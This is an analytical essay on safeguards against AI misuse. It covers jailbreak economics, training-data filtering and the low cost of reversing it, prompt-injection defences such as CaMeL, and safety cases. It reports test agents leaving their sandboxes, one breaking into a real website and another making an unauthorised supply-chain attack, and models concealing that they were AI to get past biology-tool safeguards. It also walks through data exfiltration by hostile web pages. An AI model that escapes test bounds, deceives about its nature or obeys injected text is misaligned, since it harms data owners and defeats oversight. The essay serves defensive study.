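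In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected developer at once and pay the finder. It would also publish how long each developer takes to fix holes. Gleave has a professional interest in how such testing works because he heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but the idea has a long record in software. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of flaws to software companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process but can't require a developer to respond.

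## How can a system depend less on its barriers holding?

Besides repairing barriers so that they fail less often, an operator can arrange the system so that a failure does less harm. Each measure that does this replaces the assumption that a barrier will recognise the attack with a different one. Only the first three measures in the table still need someone or something to notice trouble.

| Measure | What it still assumes |
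|---|---|
| Send doubtful requests to a weaker model | A classifier flags the request, and the weaker model can't do the same harm |
| Act on accounts | Reviews notice a pattern, and new accounts are hard to get |
| Make actions reversible | Someone notices the damage while there is still time to undo it |
| Reserve the strongest abilities for verified users | The checks pick out trustworthy people, and nobody else can get the ability elsewhere |
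| Leave dangerous knowledge out of training | Nobody puts it back |
| Give agents few permissions | The software enforces the limits on every route |
| Add safeguards outside the model | The attacker still needs something that other people control |

### Weaker models and account limits

OpenAI and Anthropic provide a fallback to a weaker model when a classifier blocks a request, so an honest user who is wrongly blocked loses less than they would from a refusal. Suppose the weaker model can do 80% of users' work. Wrongly rerouting 5% of requests then loses about as much useful work as wrongly refusing 1%, so the operator can set a wider safety margin. An attack that the classifier misses still reaches the strong model, though. The operator also has to test the weaker model with its own barriers off to check that it lacks the dangerous ability.

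Account action covers a longer period than one request. In some cases, a person at OpenAI also reviews the account. Repeated attempts to get forbidden laboratory help can lead to action, as can a pattern of requests that escalates towards harm. How much this limits an attacker depends on how often the barriers fail:

harmful answers before a ban ≈ flags allowed × (share of requests that get through ÷ share that the system flags)

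Banning accounts based only on blocked requests limits an attacker least when the barrier has failed. Suppose the operator bans an account after five flags. If 10% of harmful requests get through and the system blocks and flags the rest, the attacker gets 0.56 answers on average before the ban. With a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, the average is 45. If a later review also flags a fifth of the answers that got through, the average falls to about 16.

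### Actions that someone can undo

An agent's mistake does less harm if someone can reverse it. Deleted files can stay in a bin for 30 days, and a payment can wait an hour before it leaves the account. This works only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be reversed.

Accidents alone justify keeping backups. OpenAI tests whether its models can work on a difficult task without overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% at avoiding this, below its predecessor's 88%, and the small model Luna scored 73%. Passing an agent's task to a smaller model as a precaution may therefore cause more accidents.

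Nobody can take back leaked records or a message that someone has read. The operator can make an agent ask before taking actions that can't be undone and let it act freely otherwise. Sol scored 98% on asking for confirmation before financial transactions and 99% on asking before high-stakes messages. But confirmation requests may protect little if they come too often, as Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests.

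### Verified users

OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive abilities for users it has checked. In its cybersecurity programme, individuals verify their identity and organisations apply for their teams. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security or return to ordinary access, which is sensible because anyone who steals such an account gets its abilities too. The biology programme admits only organisations, and OpenAI reviews both the institution and its planned work. In both programmes, OpenAI keeps monitoring in place and does not allow the highest-risk kinds of help.

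*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes tiers of access for specialised biology software. It covers how to rank the tools by risk, what makes a user legitimate, and how to verify users.

Someone who passes an identity check may still misuse the system. Limiting access to people who pass also protects little if others can get the same ability elsewhere. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify biological AI tools or build their own.

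A developer can enforce the restriction by offering two models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a version trained without the dangerous material and giving trusted users the full version. Jailbreaking the public version would then unlock much less.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology, which serves both medicine and weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The researchers flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last stage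 of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models scored near chance on dual-use biology when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect at Anthropic. Removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data cut the model's margin above chance on a test of harmful abilities by 33%. For example, if an unfiltered model scored 55% on questions where guessing gives 25%, the filtered one would score about 45%.

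Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result later, by training the knowledge out of a finished model, but the knowledge comes back easily. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes dangerous material. Fine-tuning, or further training on new text, quickly undid the protection even when the text had nothing to do with biology. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores on dual-use biology.

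Filtering also held up better against deliberate fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the other protections. They also added false biology documents to the training data, but found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

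*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that filtering pretraining data helps because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. But someone can still teach the model that ability. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model, so it doesn't apply to every attacker.

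Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test on models that predict the properties of proteins. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Restoring the largest model's lost performance cost $47 to $79 in computing. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took less than half a percent of the computing used to train the model. The cost rose with model size, so a much larger model would cost more to restore.

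The filter also worked unevenly across virus families. It lowered the largest model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Most of that drop came from retroviruses, while the drop for the family that includes influenza was only 0.018. An average can therefore hide a dangerous subject that the filter barely affected. Scale Labs found a related problem in other biological models, where simple methods could extract signals of dual-use knowledge that may have survived the filtering.

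A developer can make the missing knowledge harder to add. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. The resulting billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. If that gain carried over to *Deep Ignorance*, a $50 attack would cost about $1,000, still a small sum for a serious group.

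An attacker can also supply the knowledge without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers, and the models used them well. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of protections withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers point out that someone who can search for a document can also read it without a model. That is less reassuring when the model is an agent that finds and combines dozens of papers, which a novice might not manage.

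Filtering training data is poorly suited to cybersecurity because so much of the dangerous knowledge is also useful. Researchers also don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities, according to the same framework.

### Agents that can't act on what they read

An agent with few permissions can do little damage even when hostile text takes it over. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

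| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
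| Two models | A model with tools gives the orders, and a model without tools reads the untrusted text | Falsify the text that comes back |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, and the program handles the untrusted text | Falsify the data in the program |
| Less context | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

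CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the two-model and program designs. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague.

1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the notes, summarise them, send the summary.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. Any instruction hidden in the notes reaches only this model.
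3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks a set of rules. For example, a rule can forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

Hidden text can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program. In an example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), hostile text changes a recipient's address, but the rules can still stop the data from going there.

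This protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and processed nearly three times as much text. No attack of the kind it was built to stop succeeded.

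Narisetty and colleagues tested another design, Progent, which checks each proposed action against rules that a language model writes. With a small open model as the agent, average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but completed tasks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The same small model wrote the rules, so Progent might lose fewer tasks with a stronger model.

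When the researchers aimed a new attack at the model that writes the rules, only 2.6% of attempts succeeded. But they tried only one handmade attack, which may also have been less persuasive to the agent, and they acknowledge that a stronger one could succeed. They also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. Nobody has yet tested designs like CaMeL as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested classifiers and trained defences.

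A design that protects one agent may not protect several working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a main agent passes jobs to others, each protected by CaMeL. Hostile text from a database stayed harmless until the main agent included it in a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent private data to an outsider.

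The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data through separate channels. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The system completed fewer tasks after the fix, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### One hostile web page, two agents

Suppose a company's agent looks up suppliers on the web and can open 10,000 customer records. Some of the pages it reads contain instructions to send those records to a stranger.

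In the first version, the agent can send email and upload files, and its only protection is a classifier that stops 99% of hostile pages. If the agent obeys every page that gets through, the chance that at least one of 200 hostile pages succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real agents resist some of these instructions, but repeated attacks are also more likely to get past that resistance. Narisetty and colleagues cite adaptive tests in which planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases after one attempt and 63.0% after a hundred.

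In the second version, the agent can't send email or get data out any other way. Because even a request for a web page can carry data, the software fetches pages only from addresses fixed before the agent opens any records, and it removes links and images from the agent's report.

| | Classifier only | No way to send data out |
|---|---|---|
| What has to fail before records leave | One decision by the classifier | The software limit on outgoing data |
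| Chance of a leak after 200 hostile pages | 87% | Doesn't grow with the number of pages if the limit works |
| Worst outcome while the limits hold | A stranger gets all 10,000 records for good | A false report, or damaged records if the agent can edit them |
| Effect of a classifier that stops 99.9% | The chance falls to 18%, with the same worst outcome | Fewer false reports |

The second agent can still do harm, because action limits don't address misleading text. An employee who believes the false report might pay a fraudulent supplier. But the company can restore damaged records from a backup, and it can't get leaked ones back. This comparison depends on the software limit covering every route out, and in 2026 similar limits failed in places where security experts worked.

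### Test environments that weren't isolated

Testers often lower a model's barriers to measure what it can do, and rely on a closed environment to contain it. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how this went wrong at two organisations that summer.

Irregular, a security company, meant to isolate its exercises from the internet and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real website, apparently because it mistook it for part of the exercise.

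AISI had connected its test to the internet on purpose, so that agents could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. No technical limit kept them within the test there, so the boundary existed only in the testers' intentions and instructions. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real accounts and services outside the simulation, and the rest involved another company's models.

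The institute started the test on 25 July and discovered the activity on 28 July, when monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It contained the activity within about an hour, but a fast response helps less if discovery takes up to three days. By then, a one-day limit on undoing actions could have expired.

Both organisations stopped the tests concerned. Irregular added safeguards to its environment and began writing containment guidance for other testers. OpenAI promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including how they request internet access or lowered barriers, how they handle passwords, and when they must stop a test. On 1 October, AISI published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Later that month, it examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain during the incident.

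Testers can check isolation before each run by having a harmless program inside the environment try every known route out, and starting the run only if every attempt fails. This would probably have caught Irregular's mistake. AISI needed a connection for its test, so it would have had to limit the agents to approved download sites or download the tools in advance.

### Models that anyone can download

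Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone can run a copy. Whoever runs it can delete the classifiers, train away the refusals and use the model without an account. The developer can't recall the copies if someone finds a weakness. Limits on an agent's permissions still protect an honest operator when the agent reads a hostile page, but a malicious operator won't set them.

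For these models, only two of the measures in the table still work against a malicious user: filtering knowledge out of the training data and adding safeguards outside the model. Filtering deserves more effort here than in a closed service, even though a skilled group can reverse it for under $100. Everyone who downloads an unfiltered model gets the ability immediately, whereas users of a filtered model also need the right data and some technical skill. That requirement probably stops many casual users but few determined groups.

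*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists testing under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. Before release, a developer can at least start by giving testers a plausible attacker's budget, perhaps $1,000, and letting them fine-tune the model. The decision to publish should then depend on what the altered model can do.

The barriers around closed models also matter only for a limited time, because a public model may offer attackers similar abilities within a few months. AISI found that two recent public models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

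### Safeguards outside the model

Some safeguards work whichever AI model the attacker used. Someone who wants to make a virus from a design will often have to order DNA, and the company that makes the DNA can check the order first. Screening software compares the sequence with known dangerous ones, and the company can also check who the customer is. Screening protects less if some suppliers skip it, because a determined buyer will look for them. The software is also less likely to recognise a dangerous sequence that is unlike the known ones.

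AI agents can use the same kind of screening software earlier in the process. *Can you create a python script to translate a DNA sequence* describes a project that connects existing screening tools to agents, because models often keep working with hazardous sequences. This only helps if the agent uses the tool, while a supplier's check doesn't depend on the agent.

In cybersecurity, the equivalent is fixing software faster. Suppose attackers need ten days to build a working attack on a newly announced flaw. A company that installs fixes after 30 days is exposed for 20 days, while one that installs them within a week isn't exposed to that attack. OpenAI says its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, though it thinks this advantage for defenders may shrink.

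If public models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, defenders with early access to a closed model have about that long to fix the flaws it finds before attackers can find them with a public one. This is the best argument for giving verified defenders strong models early. Early access helps only if the owners of vulnerable systems install the fixes, which some owners of old equipment can't easily do.

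### Do these measures just move the trust elsewhere?

These measures restrict useful work, as the lost tasks in the CaMeL and Progent tests show, and verified access excludes honest researchers who don't belong to a recognised institution. A critic could also object that the measures only replace trust in one component with trust in another. The restrictions are easiest to justify on the paths that lead to severe harm. An agent that reads only public pages and holds no private data needs few limits. If an agent reads strangers' text, holds private records and can send data out, removing any one of these three stops attackers from using hostile text to steal the records, so the operator can remove the one its users will miss least.

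Some tasks don't allow a clean separation between untrusted text and the agent's actions. If a user wants an agent to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar, a stranger's text has to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem with such designs, because the usual answer is to ask the user for approval, and users get tired of approving. A narrower permission can help. If the agent can add a private calendar entry but can't invite anyone or delete anything, the worst outcome is a false appointment.

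Designs such as CaMeL move trust to another component but don't eliminate it. CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text may also paste in an attack. Moving trust helps when the attacker can't influence the newly trusted component and the operator can check it.

In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied whether biological design tools could include safeguards that stop AI agents from operating them for non-experts. The safeguards were ineffective, largely because several leading models hid or misrepresented the fact that they were AI systems. Withholding email permission from an agent, by contrast, doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, and the operator can check the restriction in a minute by telling the agent to send an email.

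## How strong must a barrier be if none is unbreakable?

An operator can withhold email from an office agent, but a public chat service has to answer strangers. Some attackers will get past its barriers, so its operator has to decide how much resistance is enough. Perfect resistance may be impossible. On 9 June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adaptive attack.

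### Does the impossibility proof work?

The proof comes from Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Kurt Gödel's result of 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The argument has three premises:

- A prompt can have any length.
- Infinitely many prompts break the policy, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text.
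- A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

Let n be a large number. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So there is some forbidden prompt x that none of them outputs, and the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs x" is true. If the checker could accept a proof of a statement like this, someone could write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. It would then output a prompt that no program of that length can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement,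 even though the statement is true.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin published this kind of argument in 1974, and it holds as a result about proofs. But it doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy and get harmful information out of the model. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt, while a filter only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden.

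Suppose a service forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it and a short program can list them, so Vassilev's premises hold, and some truths about the programs that output these prompts are unprovable. Yet a one-line filter that looks for the word blocks every forbidden prompt. The proof also relies on a program that can go through all the forbidden prompts up to a given length. That program could check whether any new prompt is forbidden, so it would be the perfect filter that Vassilev rules out.

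Vassilev offers a second version of the proof for real models, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. This version has the same gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about x is false, and the proof counts the checker's failure to accept a false statement as a success.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. For the same reason, no filter can correctly sort all code under a policy that forbids code that would eventually do some particular damage. A filter can still stop all the harmful code by blocking everything it can't clear, but it will also block a lot of harmless code. Turing's result doesn't determine how often a filter will miss harmful code or block harmless code in practice.

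Experience gives better evidence than the proof does that today's barriers can fail, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. An operator can't tell from the proof or AISI's results how many resources the next jailbreak will take. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find one. In NIST's announcement, he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating continuously, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. This is good advice whether or not the proof works, and his goal is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have.

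### What continual repair can achieve

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, take Vassilev's result for fixed safeguards as given and ask what happens when developers keep updating them. They assume that testers have at least a probability ε of finding each open attack in every round, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. With N possible attacks, the developer has repaired all of them with probability at least 1 − δ after this many rounds:

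rounds = ln(N/δ) / ε

For a million attacks, a 1% chance of discovery in each weekly round and 95% confidence, that is about 1,680 weeks, or 32 years.

Testers can block every attack sooner if each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose they try one of 10,000 attacks at random in each round. If each repair blocks only the attack they tried, blocking all of them takes about 98,000 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 520 rounds.

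Products also change, and longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. Some attack may therefore work at any given moment, even if developers eventually fix each one. Updates can also undo earlier repairs, because further training can weaken a model's refusals. An operator therefore needs to estimate how much harm attackers can do while some attacks still work.

### A safety case for misuse

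A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for safety cases which show that misuse risk is "tolerably low", a standard that a breakable barrier can meet.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included AISI, works through such a case for an imaginary developer. The case covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so it doesn't apply to governments or skilled groups. The developer sets a limit on expected harm and then takes four steps.

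1. Measure the effort. Experts write requests that represent the path to harm, and testers try to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given amount of time. Testers earn more for successes and own no shares in the company. Real bans would interrupt the search, so the developer instead adds the time a ban would cost. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.
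2. Model the attackers. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. They do this for a world without the AI model and for one with an unprotected version. The developer then adds the time needed to get past the barriers.
3. Estimate the added harm with the formula below.
4. Keep updating. After release, testers go on searching, including on social media and black markets. If the estimate approaches the limit, the developer repairs the barriers or restricts access within a month.

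added harm = attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the protected model − average chance without any model)

The published equation for the risk without a model uses the success rates of the unprotected model, which looks like a misprint.

For example, suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that would do $100 million of damage, and getting past the barriers takes up two-thirds of their time. Three months with the protected model then gets them as far as one month with the unprotected one. All the figures in the table are invented.

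| Time before giving up | Attempts per year | Success without the model | Success with an unprotected model | Success with barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 15 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 1% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.065 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The unprotected model adds 0.415 successes a year, or $41.5 million of expected damage. The protected model adds 0.015, or $1.5 million, even though anyone who spends enough time can get past its barriers. Slowing attackers down prevents most of the harm because most of them give up. The remaining harm comes from the five who persist for a year. If ten persisted, the added damage would double to $3 million with the same barriers.

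Only some of the inputs come from measurements.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the barriers | Tests, which the developer extrapolates |
| Time lost to bans | A separate test, plus judgement about illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model | Experts' interpretation of capability tests |
| Requests an attacker makes per day | Experts' interpretation of capability tests |
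| Chance of success without the model | Expert guess |
| Attempts per year | Expert guess |
| How long attackers persist | Expert guess |
| Damage per success | Expert guess |
| One month to respond | An arbitrary figure, as the researchers acknowledge |

If the guesses for attempts and damage are both too low by a factor of five, the true harm is 25 times the estimate. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but believe an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right if the developer publishes the range of results that plausible guesses produce, because a single figure would look far more precise than it is.

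The researchers also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the barriers useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a response within one month was fast enough. It took that long because they assumed an attempt takes weeks or months. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such cases to future work. This limitation matters especially in cybersecurity, where an agent may finish an attack quickly.

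The simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but an easier attack may attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

### One search, many users

Testers measure what a jailbreak costs the person who finds it, but others can use it for much less. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak was $14,200 for the strongest models it tested. If a jailbreak cost that much to find and its users split the cost equally, each would pay only a fraction of it.

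| Users before the repair | Cost per user |
|---|---|
| 1 | $14,200 |
| 10 | $1,420 |
| 100 | $142 |
| 1,000 | $14.20 |
| 10,000 | $1.42 |

If 20 new people a day use the jailbreak and it works for 50 days, 1,000 people share the cost and each pays $14.20. If the operator finds and closes the hole after five days, only 100 people share it and each pays $142. To make each person pay $142 without closing the hole sooner, the operator would need a barrier that costs $142,000 to break.

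Fixing a jailbreak quickly matters even more when it spreads from user to user. If it starts with one user and the number doubles every week, 32 people have it after five weeks and 1,024 after ten. Fixing it in five weeks instead of ten raises the cost per user from about $14 to $444.

Fast repair can also make selling jailbreaks unprofitable. A seller who charges $100 makes a profit of $85,800 from 1,000 buyers, but loses $4,200 if the jailbreak is fixed after the first 100 sales. The imaginary developer in the safety case also buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them, so that it can fix them sooner.

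When someone shares a jailbreak for free, others can use it however much work it took to find. They still risk bans and must do the rest of the work needed to cause harm. Some jailbreaks also work on later models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The average cost per user is also a poor guide when one person could cause a catastrophe, because $14,200 is a small sum for a determined group.

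### Attackers with cheaper searches

Automation can lower the cost of finding a jailbreak, but the usual test results don't show by how much. According to *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (2026), a success rate after a given number of queries measures how often an attack works, not what it costs. Suppose AI tools cut the cost of finding a jailbreak from $14,200 to $1,420. If new people start using the jailbreak at a steady rate, the operator has to patch it ten times as fast to keep the cost per user the same.

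Majumdar and Chavan examine when an attacker would stop searching altogether. In their model, the defender first invests in finding and repairing holes, and the attacker then decides how much effort to spend. The attacker gives up if:

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of access × search productivity / cost of effort

The discovery rate is how fast the defender finds and fixes a hole that nobody has exploited yet. The repair rate is how fast the defender closes a hole that an attacker is already using. The value of access is what the attacker gains per unit of time while the hole stays open.

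If AI makes the attacker's search ten times as productive, the defender has to raise the left side tenfold, for example by making both discovery and repair about 3.2 times as fast. But if AI also makes the defender's discovery ten times as fast, the two effects cancel out.

When attacks become very cheap, the best response may be to concentrate on repair. In one numerical example where the attacker's costs fell to an eighth of their usual level, the defender did best by putting all additional money into faster repair. This reduced the expected time under attack to 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 if the defender could pay only for discovery, and also lowered the total cost.

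The researchers chose these parameters for illustration and didn't fit them to real attacks. They also assume that the attacker knows the defender's rates and weighs costs against benefits, and that the harm grows with the time a hole stays open. The model therefore describes a criminal who profits from continued access better than someone who needs only one answer to build a weapon.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

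An attacker who can get the same help from several models can choose the one that costs the least to break, which was about $58 in FAR.AI's tests. Raising the cost of breaking the strongest model from $14,200 to $100,000 would therefore affect only attackers who need something the weaker models can't do.

Trying several services does carry a risk for the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that attackers may give up or be noticed by security staff before they find a vulnerable model. But if companies don't share what they see, each knows only about the attempts on its own service.

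Waiting for more capable models probably won't close the gap between providers. Davies reports that capability scores explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes the improvements to investment in engineering.

Providers with weak barriers can also distort a competitor's safety case. A developer measures how much harm its model adds compared with a world without it. If a similar model with weak barriers is already available, the new one adds little harm. Its developer can then meet its limit because a competitor failed to protect its own model, and two careless companies could each use the other's weak barriers to justify their own.

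A shared minimum standard avoids this problem because every model has to meet it, whatever other companies do. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI services. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that a full safety case needs deep risk modelling and more rigorous testing, but consider a minimum level much easier to set.

### Strict limits or wider access?

Barriers that slow attackers also hinder honest users. In the example of the 100 attackers, suppose a stricter classifier would prevent the remaining $1.5 million of added damage but take an hour a month from each of 100,000 security engineers. At $50 an hour, the lost time would be worth $60 million a year, far more than the damage prevented. If a successful attack did $100 billion of damage instead of $100 million, the same classifier would prevent $1.5 billion of expected damage, which would easily justify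 the lost time.

False blocks in cybersecurity may do more harm than the value of lost working hours suggests. If a blocked engineer fails to find a flaw, an attacker with another model may find it first. In biology, a block may delay a researcher's work on a vaccine or treatment, though far fewer people need help with the most dangerous experiments.

The uncertainty in the safety case is a good argument for strict limits. A developer has a commercial reason to choose favourable guesses, while most of the people a mistake would harm don't profit from the release. If experts can't tell whether five or fifty people a year will keep trying to break a barrier, planning for five could be disastrous. Repairing a classifier later also can't undo permanent damage, such as that from a pandemic.

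Supporters of wider access can reply, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that requiring models to have no known jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions two ways to justify a release besides barriers. A developer can show that the model's abilities pose no unacceptable risk even without barriers, or society can prepare for those abilities, for example by protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Society can prepare faster if defenders can use capable models.

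The case for strict limits is stronger where one successful attack could kill thousands of people. In most cybersecurity work, wider access is easier to justify because blocking legitimate requests leaves flaws unfixed, and victims of attacks can often recover. But an attack on a hospital or power grid can also kill people, so limits should depend on the possible damage, not just the subject.

The developer shouldn't set that limit alone. Aviation regulators don't let aircraft makers choose their own limit, but in the example safety case the developer chooses the value of the limit, T.
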